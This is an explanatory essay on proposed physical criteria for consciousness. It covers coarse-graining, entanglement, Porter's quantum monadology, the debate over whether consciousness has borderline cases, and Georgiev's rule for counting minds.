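# Which physical systems are conscious: proposed criteria, the boundary between big and small subsystems, and the status of simulations

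## What it takes to say which physical systems are conscious

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Almost everyone agrees that a waking human being is conscious and a pillow is not. There is much less agreement about insects, foetuses, unresponsive patients and computers. Physicists, neuroscientists and philosophers have proposed *criteria* of consciousness, which are rules for determining whether a system is conscious from a physical description of it. Four families of criteria tie consciousness to quantum entanglement, integrated information, computation or irreversible physical change. They give different answers for many systems, including simulated brains.

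### The Pretty-Hard Problem

The "hard problem", as the philosopher David Chalmers named it, is the question of why any physical process comes with experience. One could know what every neuron does when a person sees red and still wonder why seeing red feels like something.

A criterion for which physical systems are conscious does not have to explain consciousness. Scott Aaronson says this explicitly in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a talk he gave to a workshop on quantum foundations. He set himself the smaller task of drawing a defensible line between the systems that people want to regard as conscious and those they do not, which he calls the Pretty-Hard Problem. Similarly, a forager can sort poisonous mushrooms from edible ones without knowing any chemistry. But the Pretty-Hard Problem is harder than this comparison suggests, because the forager can find out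 who fell ill, while nobody has a comparable check on whether a system other than oneself has experience.

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2015) takes a similar approach from physics. He starts from what he takes to be a hard fact, that some arrangements of particles (a brain) feel conscious while others (a pillow) do not, and asks which properties of the arrangement make the difference.

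Keeping the two problems apart answers a common objection to any proposed criterion, which is that it doesn't explain why the systems that meet it have experience. Aaronson points out that the objection applies equally to every candidate, so it gives no reason to favour one over another. It applies to integrated computation, to carbon-based biology, and even to the view that everything is conscious, which leaves unexplained what gives a stapler a mind. He prefers to judge criteria by how well they handle many test cases and thought experiments. This seems right but limited, because the test cases rely on intuitions about which things are conscious, and those intuitions are weakest for the strange systems where a criterion would be most useful.

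### What a criterion has to deliver

A criterion for consciousness should at least determine whether a given system is conscious, but many proposals give only necessary conditions. Tegmark's four basic principles (a conscious system stores a lot of information, processes a lot of it, is fairly independent of its surroundings, and does not consist of nearly independent parts) are conjectured necessary conditions, and so is the irreversibility that Aaronson considers. If such a condition is correct, a system that fails it is not conscious, but a system that meets it may or may not be.

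Whether a system is conscious should also follow from its physics, without help from someone who already knows how to interpret it. Tegmark illustrates the problem with bits. He counts the position of certain electrons in his computer's memory as a bit, and likewise the position of certain sodium ions in a brain, since they determine whether a neuron is firing. But particles do not come with labels marking some of their positions as logical ones and zeros, so a criterion that begins with bits already assumes some principle for identifying them.

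A useful criterion also has to pick out which of several overlapping systems has the experience, and how many experiences there are. Suppose a criterion classifies a human head as conscious. The head contains a brain, along with bone and blood. The brain contains two hemispheres, and the brain plus the chair underneath it is a physical system too. Tegmark requires integration for a similar reason. He thinks that if a system consisted of nearly independent pieces, the pieces would feel like separate conscious entities. Aaronson describes a computer that simulates a brain, running the code three times and taking the majority vote purely to guard against errors. Even someone certain that the computer hosts consciousness might not know whether it has produced one mind or three.

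Ideally, a criterion would also specify what a conscious system experiences, such as pain or the sight of something red. Tegmark hopes that knowing the right physical properties could let us identify every conscious entity in a physical system and calculate what it perceives. A criterion that falls short of this can still have value, but a theory that predicts the content of experience can be tested in more ways, because people can compare its predictions with their reports of their own experience.

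### Exact states and coarse ones

All of this requires a way to describe physical systems. A *subsystem* is a part of the physical world that we treat as having its own state. A *state* is a description of how that part is at a given moment, and it can be more or less detailed.

Suppose a sealed container holds four gas molecules. If we treat being in the left or right half as the only physical fact about a molecule, the container has 2⁴ = 16 exact states, or *microstates*. "Two molecules on the left" is a *macrostate*, a coarser description that six of the microstates satisfy. Grouping the microstates by the number of molecules on the left gives five macrostates, which contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates.

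That way of sorting is a *coarse-graining*, a choice of which microstates to group together. Another is to ask only whether one particular molecule is on the left, which gives two macrostates of eight microstates each. The finest coarse-graining treats every microstate as its own macrostate, while the coarsest puts all sixteen in a single group, so that the container's macrostate never changes. Including these two extremes, there are more than ten billion ways to group sixteen microstates, and a brain has vastly more than sixteen.

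In practice, people group microscopic states in whatever way is useful. Temperature and pressure are good macroscopic quantities because they predict one another without information about individual molecules. A memory chip stores a 1 when the charge on a capacitor is above some threshold, so an enormous number of electron arrangements count as the same 1. An engineer can move the threshold slightly without harm, as long as the charge spends almost no time near it.

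### Qubits and entanglement

Quantum mechanics changes what an exact state is. The smallest example is the *qubit*, a system with two distinguishable states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, such as the two spin directions of an electron. A qubit can be in either state or in a *superposition*, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The numbers a and b, called *amplitudes*, may be negative or complex, and they satisfy |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring whether the qubit is 0 or 1 gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|².

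A qubit differs from a coin because its amplitudes can cancel, so a second operation can undo the first, which a second coin toss never does. The Hadamard gate, a standard operation, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it once to |0⟩ gives even odds for a measurement. Applying it twice without measuring in between returns the qubit to |0⟩ with certainty, because the two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel. This cancelling and reinforcing of amplitudes is called *interference*.

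Now put two qubits side by side and write |01⟩ for "the first is 0 and the second is 1". In the state

|0⟩(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 = (|00⟩ + |01⟩)/√2

the first qubit is in |0⟩ and the second is in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Each has a state of its own, and the state of the pair is the product of the two. Compare

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Suppose this state too were a product, (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(c|0⟩ + d|1⟩). Multiplying out gives ac|00⟩ + ad|01⟩ + bc|10⟩ + bd|11⟩. The target state has no |01⟩ or |10⟩ term, so ad and bc must both be zero, which makes abcd zero. But ac and bd must each equal 1/√2, which makes abcd one half, so no choice of numbers works. The pair has a definite state, but neither qubit has a *pure* state of its own, meaning one that a list of amplitudes can express. This is called *entanglement*, which means that the state of the whole is not a product of states of its parts.

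A *tensor factor* is a part of a composite quantum system that has its own state, so that the total state is the product of the states of such parts. In the first example each qubit is a tensor factor, while in the second only the pair is. Adding a third qubit in the state |0⟩ to the entangled pair gives two tensor factors, one with two qubits and the other with one. The terms "big" and "small" tensor factors refer to the same kind of difference on a larger scale.

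The examples started with the system already divided into these qubits, though it could be divided differently. A division of a system's space of possible states into spaces for its parts is a *factorisation*, and the other notions depend on it. As a comment under Aaronson's post of his cartoon *THE TALK* points out, one must divide up the state space before one can call a system isolated. An isolated system occupies one of the parts, and the Hamiltonian (the mathematical object that governs how states change) acts on that part alone.

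Entangled states also take many more numbers to describe than product states. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩. Three have eight, and *n* qubits have 2ⁿ. A product state of a hundred qubits can be described with 200 amplitudes, two for each qubit, but a general state takes about 10³⁰. Measurement gives access to very little of this, since reading out *n* qubits yields only *n* ordinary bits. Still, Aaronson's *Quantum Information Supremacy* presents an experiment that is evidence that the huge list of amplitudes is not just an artefact of the notation. On a trapped-ion quantum computer, the experimenters used 12 qubits to carry out a task for which the most memory-efficient classical method provably needs between 62 and 382 bits.

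### Reduced states and decoherence

Neither half of the entangled pair has a pure state, but an experimenter who holds only one half can still predict the results of measurements on it. The *reduced state* of a part gives the probabilities for every measurement on that part alone. Physicists write it as a table of numbers called a density matrix. For a qubit in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the rows are (½, ½) and (½, ½). For one half of the entangled pair, they are (½, 0) and (0, ½). Both qubits give even odds for 0 and 1. After a Hadamard gate, the first qubit always gives 0, but the second still gives even odds because the off-diagonal entries in its matrix, which represent interference, are zero.

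A joint measurement can distinguish the states (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2, yet each qubit has the same reduced state in both. The difference is a fact about the pair that the qubits' individual reduced states do not capture. This is a large part of why entanglement attracts people looking for a physical whole that is more than a collection of parts.

*Decoherence* is what happens to interference when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings. Go back to the qubit that passes through two Hadamard gates and returns to |0⟩. Between the gates, let it meet a second qubit, which starts in |0⟩ and flips if the first is in |1⟩. The pair is now in (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The second gate, acting on the first qubit, produces

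(|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩)/2.

The two terms in which the first qubit is 1 no longer cancel, because they now differ in the second qubit. The first qubit therefore comes out 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a single stray particle is enough to destroy the interference. Reversing the interaction before the second gate would restore it. That is easy with one extra qubit but practically impossible with the air and light in a room, which is why decoherence in everyday objects is permanent for all practical purposes. Decoherence doesn't require an observer. As Aaronson remarks, trillions of decoherence events happen every second in stars and asteroids and on uninhabited planets.

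### The quantum box

The hardest case for the four kinds of criteria to handle came up in a comment section on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Nobody wrote the discussion up as a paper, and none of the participants claimed to have a finished theory.

*Cryonics Wants To Be Big* argued that storing frozen bodies for later revival would get much cheaper at scale. A follow-up post of 6 July 2010, *A proposal for a cryogenic grave for cryonics*, calculated how large a tank of liquid nitrogen would have to be to last a century without a refill. Some of the comments discuss whether the self would survive freezing, which led to the quantum theory of mind of one participant, Mitchell Porter. *How to think like a quantum monadologist* states the theory's central hypothesis that conscious states are states of a single physical entity, the self, and that one tensor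 factor represents the self. In the discussion, Porter added that this factor must be a big one. He said that many small factors, interacting in the right way, could imitate a conscious mind without being conscious, and that an ordinary computer simulating a brain would do this.

Another commenter asked what would make the line between small and big factors any less fuzzy than a line between macrostates. The commenter described a device in which a classical computer simulates a brain and sends its internal states into a "quantum box" of entangled particles, perhaps 10² of them, perhaps 10²⁰. The box's output is discarded. The commenter asked whether adding the box would make the simulation conscious, and "How in principle can we determine that it will or will not?"

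If each particle is a qubit, describing the smaller box of 100 particles takes about 10³⁰ amplitudes, while describing the larger box of 10²⁰ particles takes a number of amplitudes that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits long. Even the larger box holds little matter by everyday standards, since 10²⁰ molecules of water weigh about three milligrams. The number of particles also does not determine the size of the tensor factors. A hundred particles in one jointly entangled state form a single factor, while the same hundred entangled only in pairs form fifty small ones. The commenter did not specify which case they meant.

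Because the outputs are discarded, nothing that happens in the box affects the simulation, which goes through the same steps and produces the same answers whether the box holds a hundred particles, 10²⁰ or none. If the simulated person says "I am conscious", she says it whether or not the box is connected, so interviewing her will not reveal whether the box made a difference. It is also unclear what the box would make a difference to, since the experience, if there is any, might belong to the computer, to the particles in the box, or to the two together.

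## Whether consciousness needs an exact physical boundary

Mitchell Porter turned to quantum mechanics because he thinks that an experience is an exact fact, that the brain states of ordinary neuroscience have inexact boundaries, and that nothing exact can consist in something inexact. This argument doesn't depend on entanglement, so someone could accept it and still reject his theory of what the exact thing is.

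### Porter's argument

Porter starts from the claim that experiences exist whatever anyone believes about them, and that each one has a definite character. If experiences are also physical, some rule must specify which physical brain states are which experiences.

Neuroscientists usually describe a brain by what its parts do, and Porter finds such descriptions fuzzy in two ways. First, they don't specify exactly which particles belong to the system. A neuron exchanges ions with the fluid around it, but we can say the neuron is firing without deciding whether a particular sodium ion at its membrane is part of it. Second, they don't specify exactly which microstates count as which functional state. A pulse that travels the whole length of the nerve fibre counts as firing and one that dies out at the start does not, but there is no exact dividing line between the two cases.

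The doubtful states do no harm in a computer, because its components spend almost no time in them. Porter objects that a rule good enough for engineering is not good enough for consciousness. He thinks that if it is a plain fact that someone is in pain, there must also be a fact about exactly which physical states are pain.

Porter also argues that because a brain's microstates can be grouped, or coarse-grained, in many ways, no macrostate model is *the* model of a given brain. If conscious states were macrostates, whether someone was conscious would depend on the choice of grouping. He regards any high-level description as partly conceptual, and so as partly dependent on a mind. He therefore considers it circular to call the mind a high-level description of the brain, because this amounts to saying that "the mind only exists in the mind".

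Porter concludes that the physical counterpart of consciousness must have exact parts and exact states, so it cannot be a macrostate. He hopes to find it in an entangled quantum system.

### Fuzzy edges and arbitrary choices

The argument combines two problems that can occur separately. "Two of the four molecules are on the left" is an exact macrostate, since each of the sixteen microstates either satisfies it or does not, but one can still ask why anyone should group the microstates that way. A mountain has the opposite problem, since everyone agrees that it is there but there is no exact point where it turns into the valley.

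A macrostate's boundaries can easily be made exact by stipulation. Suppose a neuron counts as firing when the voltage at the far end of its fibre passes an exact value, and a similar rule determines which ions belong to the neuron. Firing, so defined, is still a macrostate, because an enormous number of microstates satisfy the definition. Requiring exact boundaries therefore does not by itself rule out macrostates.

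Such a line seems arbitrary. On this kind of theory, two shades of red might differ by the firing of one neuron among thousands, and that neuron might count as a colour neuron only because it has ten receptors of the right type rather than nine. It is hard to believe that a law of nature would depend on such details. This doubt is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about what laws of nature are like, and it does not establish the impossibility Porter claims.

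The choice of grouping is also less free than he suggests, because the way a system changes makes some groupings better than others. Suppose that at each step the first molecule goes to the half of the container where the second was, the second to where the third was, the third to where the fourth was, and the fourth to where the first was. The number of molecules on the left stays the same, so the current number determines the next. But the first molecule's position does not determine its next position, which depends on where the second molecule is. Grouping by number therefore gives a law at the level of macrostates, while grouping by the first molecule's position does not. This difference is a fact about the gas and does not depend on who is observing it.

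At least 203 groupings pass the test. The rule moves the sixteen microstates around six separate cycles, and each of the 203 ways of merging whole cycles produces a grouping that passes. The dynamics therefore exclude most of the ten billion groupings, but anyone who identifies a mind with a macrostate needs a further condition to choose among the rest. Some philosophers think the remaining freedom is so large that any object implements any computation, which would be a serious problem for computational criteria.

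### Is temperature real enough?

The commenter who devised the quantum box doubted that something must be an exact physical entity to have effects. The commenter asked whether temperature exists as a physical entity, and whether the same is true of whatever makes a refrigerator a thermostat. Porter answered that causation by macrostates is statistical. On this view, cause and effect operate among exact microstates, and a law about temperature or entropy summarises what most microstates do. Entropy rises, for example, because most paths through the space of microstates lead from small regions into large ones.

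That is the standard account of entropy, but it does not support Porter's argument, because statistical facts about molecules are still objective. Ponds froze before anyone had a concept of temperature, even though there is no exact number of molecules at which a cluster begins to have a temperature. Something can therefore be objective without being exact, so Porter needs a separate reason for thinking that consciousness is both.

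Porter seems to rely on how definite experience feels to the person having it. Another participant in the discussion replied that Porter trusted his impressions of consciousness too much, and that they were a weak basis for a theory. Even if the boundary of consciousness is somewhat vague, some people could still be definitely conscious, just as a man with no hair is definitely bald although other men are borderline cases.

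### The self-model reply

The commenter also argued that one coarse-graining of a brain, or way of grouping its states, is special because the brain itself contains it. When a person thinks "I want to know more", she uses concepts such as self, desire and memory to represent, roughly, the state of her own brain, and those concepts group brain states in a particular way. Different observers who studied the brain closely enough would agree on what its self-model was, so the grouping would not depend on the observer.

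The commenter turned this into a necessary condition for consciousness. There must be a coarse-graining under which the macrostate of the whole system is isomorphic to the physical state of one of its parts, meaning that their elements correspond one to one and the relations between elements are preserved. For example, a map of a town that hangs in the town hall is a part of the town that matches the whole in this way.

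Two edits to the comment weakened the proposal. In one, the commenter accepted that the map would need a minimum amount of information, presumably because a laptop that displays its own battery level would otherwise come close to qualifying. In the other, the commenter withdrew the isomorphism condition as too limiting, since it would require another level of coarse-graining, and promised to look for a different definition. The extra level is needed because the cells that hold the self-model have far more physical detail than the thought "I want to know more". To find the thought in them, one must first choose how to group their microstates, which the self-model was meant to make unnecessary.

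A repaired version of the self-model reply might count only the differences within the self-model that change what the rest of the brain does. The grouping would then depend on causes and effects inside the brain rather than on an observer's convenience, which would solve the problem of choice. The problem of fuzziness would remain, because there is no exact answer to how large an effect has to be.

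The commenter replied to the charge of circularity by calling it a recursion, not a paradox, since the mind depends only on itself and not on some other mind. This reply is incomplete because a recursive definition needs a starting point, and there is none if a mind must already exist to provide the description that brings it into existence. But Porter's charge also has a weakness, because it treats a macrostate as a description. A pattern can exist without anyone describing it. The sixteen microstates, for example, fall into five groups by number whether or not anybody counts. If the physical structure of the brain settles which grouping matters, the circularity disappears. If nothing settles it, Porter has a good objection, but it is the same as the problem of choice.

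### Present or absent, sharp or fuzzy, more or less

Porter's premise that experience is exact corresponds to a position in the academic debate over whether consciousness is *vague*. A vague property, such as baldness, has borderline cases, in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that something has the property. Being exactly equal to four is a property with no borderline cases.

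Someone can deny that consciousness has borderline cases and still accept that it comes in degrees. In *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), the philosopher Jonathan Simon compares consciousness to a light, which may be brighter or dimmer but is on if it gives any light at all. He accepts that experience varies in intensity, and denies only that "this creature is conscious" can be partly true. Peter Carruthers takes a similar position in a blog post, *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), where he calls the consciousness of a mental state all-or-nothing. He points out that a patient can be barely awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, but being barely awake definitely feels like something.

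Whether the physical basis of consciousness is sharp is a separate question. An exact quantity can still vary, as the number of particles in a system does. And experience could be strictly present or absent without any natural break in its physical basis. If experience depends only on the exact physical state and has no borderline cases, then each microstate either comes with experience or does not. But the dividing line might fall within a smooth range of voltages, at a point that is not physically special.

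### Why borderline experience seems impossible

The closest academic argument to Porter's is in Michael Antony's *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006). Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of several familiar theories are false. These include the identity theory, which equates experiences with brain states; functionalism, which defines them by their causes and effects; and forms of dualism on which non-physical experiences accompany complex physical or functional properties. Giving up materialism therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because a dualist also needs a rule for which brains come with experiences. But Antony leaves open the possibility that our concept is sharp and mistaken.

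*Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) defends the view that the concept of consciousness is sharp. It sets four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that conscious states fail some of them. *Borderline consciousness* (Eric Schwitzgebel, 2023) summarises the central difficulty. To grasp "bald" as a vague concept, one pictures a row of people with gradually less hair, but consciousness seems to have no property that corresponds to hair. Having a point of view will not do, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Having a certain physical structure will not do either, because our concept of consciousness is neutral between materialism and its rivals and includes no such structure.

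Simon thinks that Antony's conditions are too weak as written and probably too strong as intended. He replaces them with the single requirement that every borderline case have a description that would show a sufficiently competent speaker *what makes it* borderline. For "tall" in a room of average European men, "He is 5 feet 10" is such a description, but "He is a borderline case of tall" is not, because it leaves out what makes him borderline.

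Simon then asks which descriptions could do the same for "conscious". He thinks physical and functional descriptions fail because we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically identical to conscious ones but without any experience. However much one hears about a creature's neurons, one can still conceive of it as definitely a zombie, so the description cannot show that it is a borderline case. Descriptions in terms of experience also fail. Someone drifting off to sleep, or listening to a tone that fades to nothing, may be unsure whether any experience remains, but it could still stop at an exact moment that they can't identify.

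Simon acknowledges an exception, Russellian monism, which holds that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that consciousness arises from matter's inner nature. We don't yet have concepts for that inner nature, but such concepts might one day let us describe borderline cases.

### Tye's attempt to have it both ways

Michael Tye had earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague, according to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In his 2021 book, Tye presents a paradox. If consciousness depends on a complex physical arrangement, it must have borderline cases, yet we cannot conceive of any. To resolve this, he proposes that every elementary particle has a basic property, *consciousness\**, which has no content of its own. A brain state inherits this property when it represents something and is "poised", or ready,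 to guide action and thought. A rock has no poised states, so it is not conscious\* even though its particles are.

In his review of Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, David Papineau objects that being poised is a matter of degree, as Tye admits. A sharp cut-off for when particles pass on their consciousness\* would be just as arbitrary as the cut-offs Tye rejects in other theories. Schwitzgebel instead reads Tye as allowing that it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right arrangement, and so whether it is conscious. But this reading brings back the borderline cases that Tye found inconceivable. On either reading, attributing a sharp property to all matter does not explain which large systems have minds.

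### The case for borderline cases

Schwitzgebel argues by elimination from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline. Few people accept that nothing is conscious. Those who hold that everything is conscious, a view called *panpsychism*, may still need a line between combinations of particles that are conscious and combinations that aren't. If every set of particles in the universe is a conscious system, however scattered, then each particle in a human body belongs to roughly 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ of them. A panpsychist who finds this excessive has to say which combinations count.

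The remaining options are a sharp line and a grey area. Most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees. In global workspace theories, for instance, information becomes conscious when it is widely available to brain processes such as memory, speech and planning, but the theories don't specify exactly how widely. Schwitzgebel concludes that consciousness is probably like baldness, a yes-or-no property that has borderline cases because it depends on something that comes in degrees.

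Consciousness might begin suddenly even if its causes are gradual, as when cooling water freezes. Schwitzgebel points out that even freezing passes through intermediate states when examined closely. Freezing also changes many properties at once, whereas people falling asleep, going under anaesthesia or developing in the womb do not always show such a sudden and general change. If consciousness switched on while almost nothing else changed, as a defender of the sharp line could propose, it would seem to make very little difference to what anyone thinks or does.

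Alternatively, the line might mark the first appearance of a speck of experience, which Schwitzgebel calls a luminous penny. But it is hard to say which animal would have only the speck. Lizards have complex vision, so a lizard that sees consciously presumably experiences more than a single grey dot, and much the same is true of ants and snails. Looking for a mind simple enough leads to systems nearly as simple as a thermostat. These difficulties don't prove that there is no line, but they make one harder to believe in.

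Schwitzgebel is more confident that borderline cases of consciousness exist than about which cases are borderline. One candidate comes from experiments in which researchers flash an image and then cover it with another. Most participants consciously see an image shown for 200 milliseconds, and ordinarily they do not see one shown for 30 milliseconds. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether they saw it. Perhaps each participant definitely did or did not have the experience, but in some cases there may be no definite answer.

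### Does failing to imagine it count as evidence?

Schwitzgebel replies that Antony and Simon ask for something incoherent. Imagining a borderline state from the inside means imagining what it is like to be in it, but there is nothing that it is determinately like. Papineau similarly argues that imagining an experience means putting oneself in a state that resembles it, so an attempt to imagine a borderline experience could at best be a borderline success. He adds that Geoffrey Hall has examined how vagueness in consciousness might prevent us from ever definitely knowing of a borderline case.

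If they are right, we would fail to imagine borderline experience whether or not it exists, so the failure is poor evidence either way. This is a better reply to the simple appeal to imagination than to Simon's argument, which concerns what a description could show to a competent speaker. To answer Simon, Schwitzgebel has to say that we are not yet fully competent with our own concept of consciousness. He compares it to the concept of gold in 1500, which picked out a real substance although nobody understood what made it gold. Simon allows that the word "conscious" may follow rules we do not fully understand, so much of the disagreement is about how incomplete our present concept is.

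The history of the concept of life partly supports Schwitzgebel. Papineau observes that many people in the nineteenth century would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought that living things had a vital force and other things lacked it. Biologists who gave up the vital force could accept viruses as borderline cases. Tye rejects the comparison, arguing that a similar change in our concept of consciousness would mean that experience had never existed. Papineau replies that the change might remove only the mistaken belief that experience involves an extra non-physical ingredient.

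If consciousness has a grey area, it does not follow that we can choose where that area lies. Brian Tomasik, quoted in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, does draw that conclusion, holding that consciousness is "up to us to define" in the way that life is. Schwitzgebel thinks that the word "consciousness" refers to an obvious property that our experiences share, and that only the edges of the property are indeterminate. In earlier work, Papineau defended a different kind of indeterminacy, in which nothing settles which property the word refers to. On that view, a silicon duplicate of a person might share her functional organisation but not her biology, and there might be no fact about whether "conscious" applies to it. Chin (2015) defends a similar view in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*.

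Schwitzgebel has since extended the argument to machines. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* notes that an artificial system could make information available to some of its processes and not to others, so that its workspace was only partly active. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) extend the idea in *Counting Subjects* to the number of minds in a system, which may also be indeterminate. On that view, Aaronson's question of whether a computer that runs a brain simulation three times hosts one mind or three may have no exact answer.

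Porter would regard such results as a sign that the theories behind them start from the wrong kind of physical property. Schwitzgebel's argument does not rule out Porter's view, because it applies to properties with a graded basis, and Schwitzgebel explicitly exempts theories that rely on genuine discontinuities at the quantum level. Entanglement seems to be a candidate for the exact property Porter wants, since the state of a quantum system either is a product of states of its parts or is not.

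## The view that a mind is one entangled quantum system

Porter wants a physical property that is exact and also explains the unity of experience. Someone who looks at a red apple, hears rain and thinks about lunch has one experience that includes all of these, rather than three simultaneous experiences. People who identify a mind with an entangled quantum system believe that entangled states have this kind of unity and that ordinary collections of particles lack it.

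### A whole without spatial parts

Porter starts from how the elements of an experience fit together. Seeing an apple involves patches of colour, the shape they form, and the thought that it is an apple. These are parts of the experience, but not in the way that a wheel is part of a car, because the thought isn't to the left of the colour. They belong together because one person has them at the same time and takes them to concern the same object.

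Neurons, by contrast, are parts of the brain in the ordinary spatial sense. Porter concludes that an experience can't be identical with an arrangement of particles in space. A dualist could accept this and add a law that pairs each arrangement with an experience. Porter would rather find a physical thing whose parts belong together in some non-spatial way, and he thought entanglement was the only example in physics. The formula for the two-qubit state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 is the same whether the qubits are a millimetre or a kilometre apart. The qubits form one system because neither has a pure state of its own.

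An entangled system also has a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. If a third particle has its own pure state, it lies outside the pair. The same condition both unites the parts and separates the whole from everything else, which is probably the view's most attractive feature.

One of Porter's readers objected that a symphony also has non-spatial parts, yet nobody thinks music requires special physics. Porter replied that "symphony" could mean a performance, the listeners' experience or an abstract score, and that these have different kinds of parts. The reader also asked about computer programs, whose elements can have complicated non-spatial relations. Porter answered that a program is physically just a pattern of charges or magnetisation, and that people supply its meaning. This answer won't persuade anyone who thinks a machine's causal organisation can itself give its states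 meaning.

The argument also does not show that an experience and an entangled state are the same kind of whole, even if both resist division. The two qubits are unified in that their amplitudes do not factor, which does not resemble seeing a patch of red as the surface of an apple. A large entangled state can have much more structure, but a theory still has to specify which structure is which experience.

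### Wigner and Lockwood

The physicist Eugene Wigner had already connected experience with pure states. *I know I am but what are you?* (Quantum Frontiers, 2025) reconstructs his argument from three assumptions: quantum mechanics applies to observers as it does to everything else, observers have definite experiences, and a mind has a definite experience only if its physical basis is in a pure state.

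Suppose Alice measures a particle that is in a superposition of 0 and 1. The first assumption implies that her brain becomes entangled with the particle, so her brain no longer has a pure state. The third then implies that she has no definite experience, which contradicts the second. Wigner gave up the first assumption and proposed that Alice's observation causes a *collapse*, in which the superposition is replaced by a single outcome. Someone who thinks that entanglement unites minds could instead say that the experience belongs to Alice and the particle together.

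The philosopher Michael Lockwood linked consciousness to quantum theory in his book *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1989). In a later essay, he gave the intuitive argument that a being with unlimited powers of reasoning could not deduce from a purely physical description of a person that the person was aware of anything. According to BLTC Research's review of the book, *Naturalistic Panpsychism?*, Lockwood thought that quantum mechanics might completely describe the form of the universe, but that what it describes is not physical in the traditional sense.

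Porter takes a similar view of the mathematics. He thinks that a list of complex numbers describes the self's structure but isn't literally the self, and that experience reveals at least part of what the self is. This general idea doesn't specify which quantum states are minds.

### Porter's jumping factors

Porter explains his version with three qubits in the state |011⟩ + |101⟩ + |110⟩, leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. On a many-worlds interpretation, all three terms are real. On a typical one-world interpretation only one is, perhaps |011⟩, and the qubits are then three separate things. But one can also write the state as

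(|01⟩ + |10⟩)|1⟩ + |110⟩

and suppose that only the first group is real. It contains two things, an entangled pair and a single qubit.

Porter proposes that the whole world consists, at any moment, of a set of tensor factors, each with its own state, and that it changes by jumping from one set to another. He calls the factors *monads*, an old philosophical term for the basic units of reality, and calls himself a quantum monadologist. He measures a monad's size by the number of amplitudes needed to specify its state, so the entangled pair has size four and the single qubit has size two. On this view, a particle is a monad that has shrunk to its smallest form, rather than a building block of larger monads.

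In Porter's view, a mind is one monad with a very large number of amplitudes. He thinks a conscious state has some minimum internal structure, including sensations, interpretations of them and thoughts about thoughts, but he does not claim that complexity produces consciousness. He thinks a two-qubit monad is too simple to have this structure, and that most monads are therefore unconscious.

Porter suggests, for example, that the self might be a large set of entangled electrons in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. The rest of the brain would consist of many small factors that compute unconsciously, bring sensory information to the self and carry out its decisions. This would explain why damage elsewhere in the brain can change what a person experiences. But when a reader asked about split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres,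 Porter admitted he had nothing to say about their experience from a quantum perspective. This is a serious omission because the theory is about the boundaries of minds.

Porter calls his account more of a research programme than a theory, and estimates that it contains about a dozen pieces of hand-waving that someone would have to replace with definite claims. For example, it lacks a rule for the jumps. Nothing yet determines whether the three qubits become a pair and a single qubit or three single qubits, which leaves the number of monads in a given quantum state undetermined.

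The view also lacks a map from quantum states to experiences. Porter suggests that each possible experience might have its own basis state (one of the distinct alternatives, like |0⟩ and |1⟩, from which superpositions are built), and that superpositions of these states might never occur. The self would then move from one distinct state to another, much as a classical machine does, and entanglement would serve only to make the self a single whole. He adds that there may be subtler ways to map states to experiences.

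### Georgiev's rule for counting minds

Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, reaches entanglement from a different starting point, the claim that experience must affect behaviour because natural selection could not otherwise have shaped it. He argues that if the brain followed deterministic equations containing only physical quantities, and produced experience as something separate from itself, its calculated future would be the same whether or not we assumed that it produced experiences, because the equations would be the same. The experiences would therefore do nothing.

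Georgiev therefore identifies the mind with the quantum state of the brain. The argument so far does not favor a quantum state over a classical one, since someone who identifies pain with a classical brain state can also say that pain makes people scream. Georgiev prefers a quantum state for two further reasons. First, deterministic classical physics leaves no room for free will as he understands it, while quantum measurements have undetermined outcomes. Second, experiences are private. Classical states are observable, but no measurement reveals the complete state of a single quantum system. His case is weaker for anyone who thinks that free will is compatible with determinism or that privacy has another explanation.

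Georgiev counts a pure state that does not factor as one mind, and a product of *k* such states as *k* minds. Under this rule, the parts of an entangled whole have no minds of their own. He uses pure states rather than reduced states to find the boundaries between minds because every collection of particles has a reduced state, but only some have a pure state.

Georgiev connects this rule with free will, which he measures by the information in a choice. Two separate qubits that each give 0 or 1 with even odds make two bits of choice between them. In the state (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 each qubit still gives even odds, but their results are always opposite, so the pair makes only one bit. He infers that the choice belongs to the pair. The count alone cannot establish this, because two sealed envelopes, one containing a 0 and the other a 1, also carry one bit between them, and nobody takes them to share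 a mind.

Georgiev accepts that every pure state is an experience, a position he calls *panexperientialism*. In his view, even a single particle with its own state has an elementary feeling, though it has no memory and cannot report anything. To stop entanglement from spreading until the universe is a single mind, he proposes that an entangled system collapses into a product state when it reaches a certain energy threshold. He leaves the threshold's value to experiment, but expects it to be far above the energy of individual particles and slightly below the total energy an active brain consumes.

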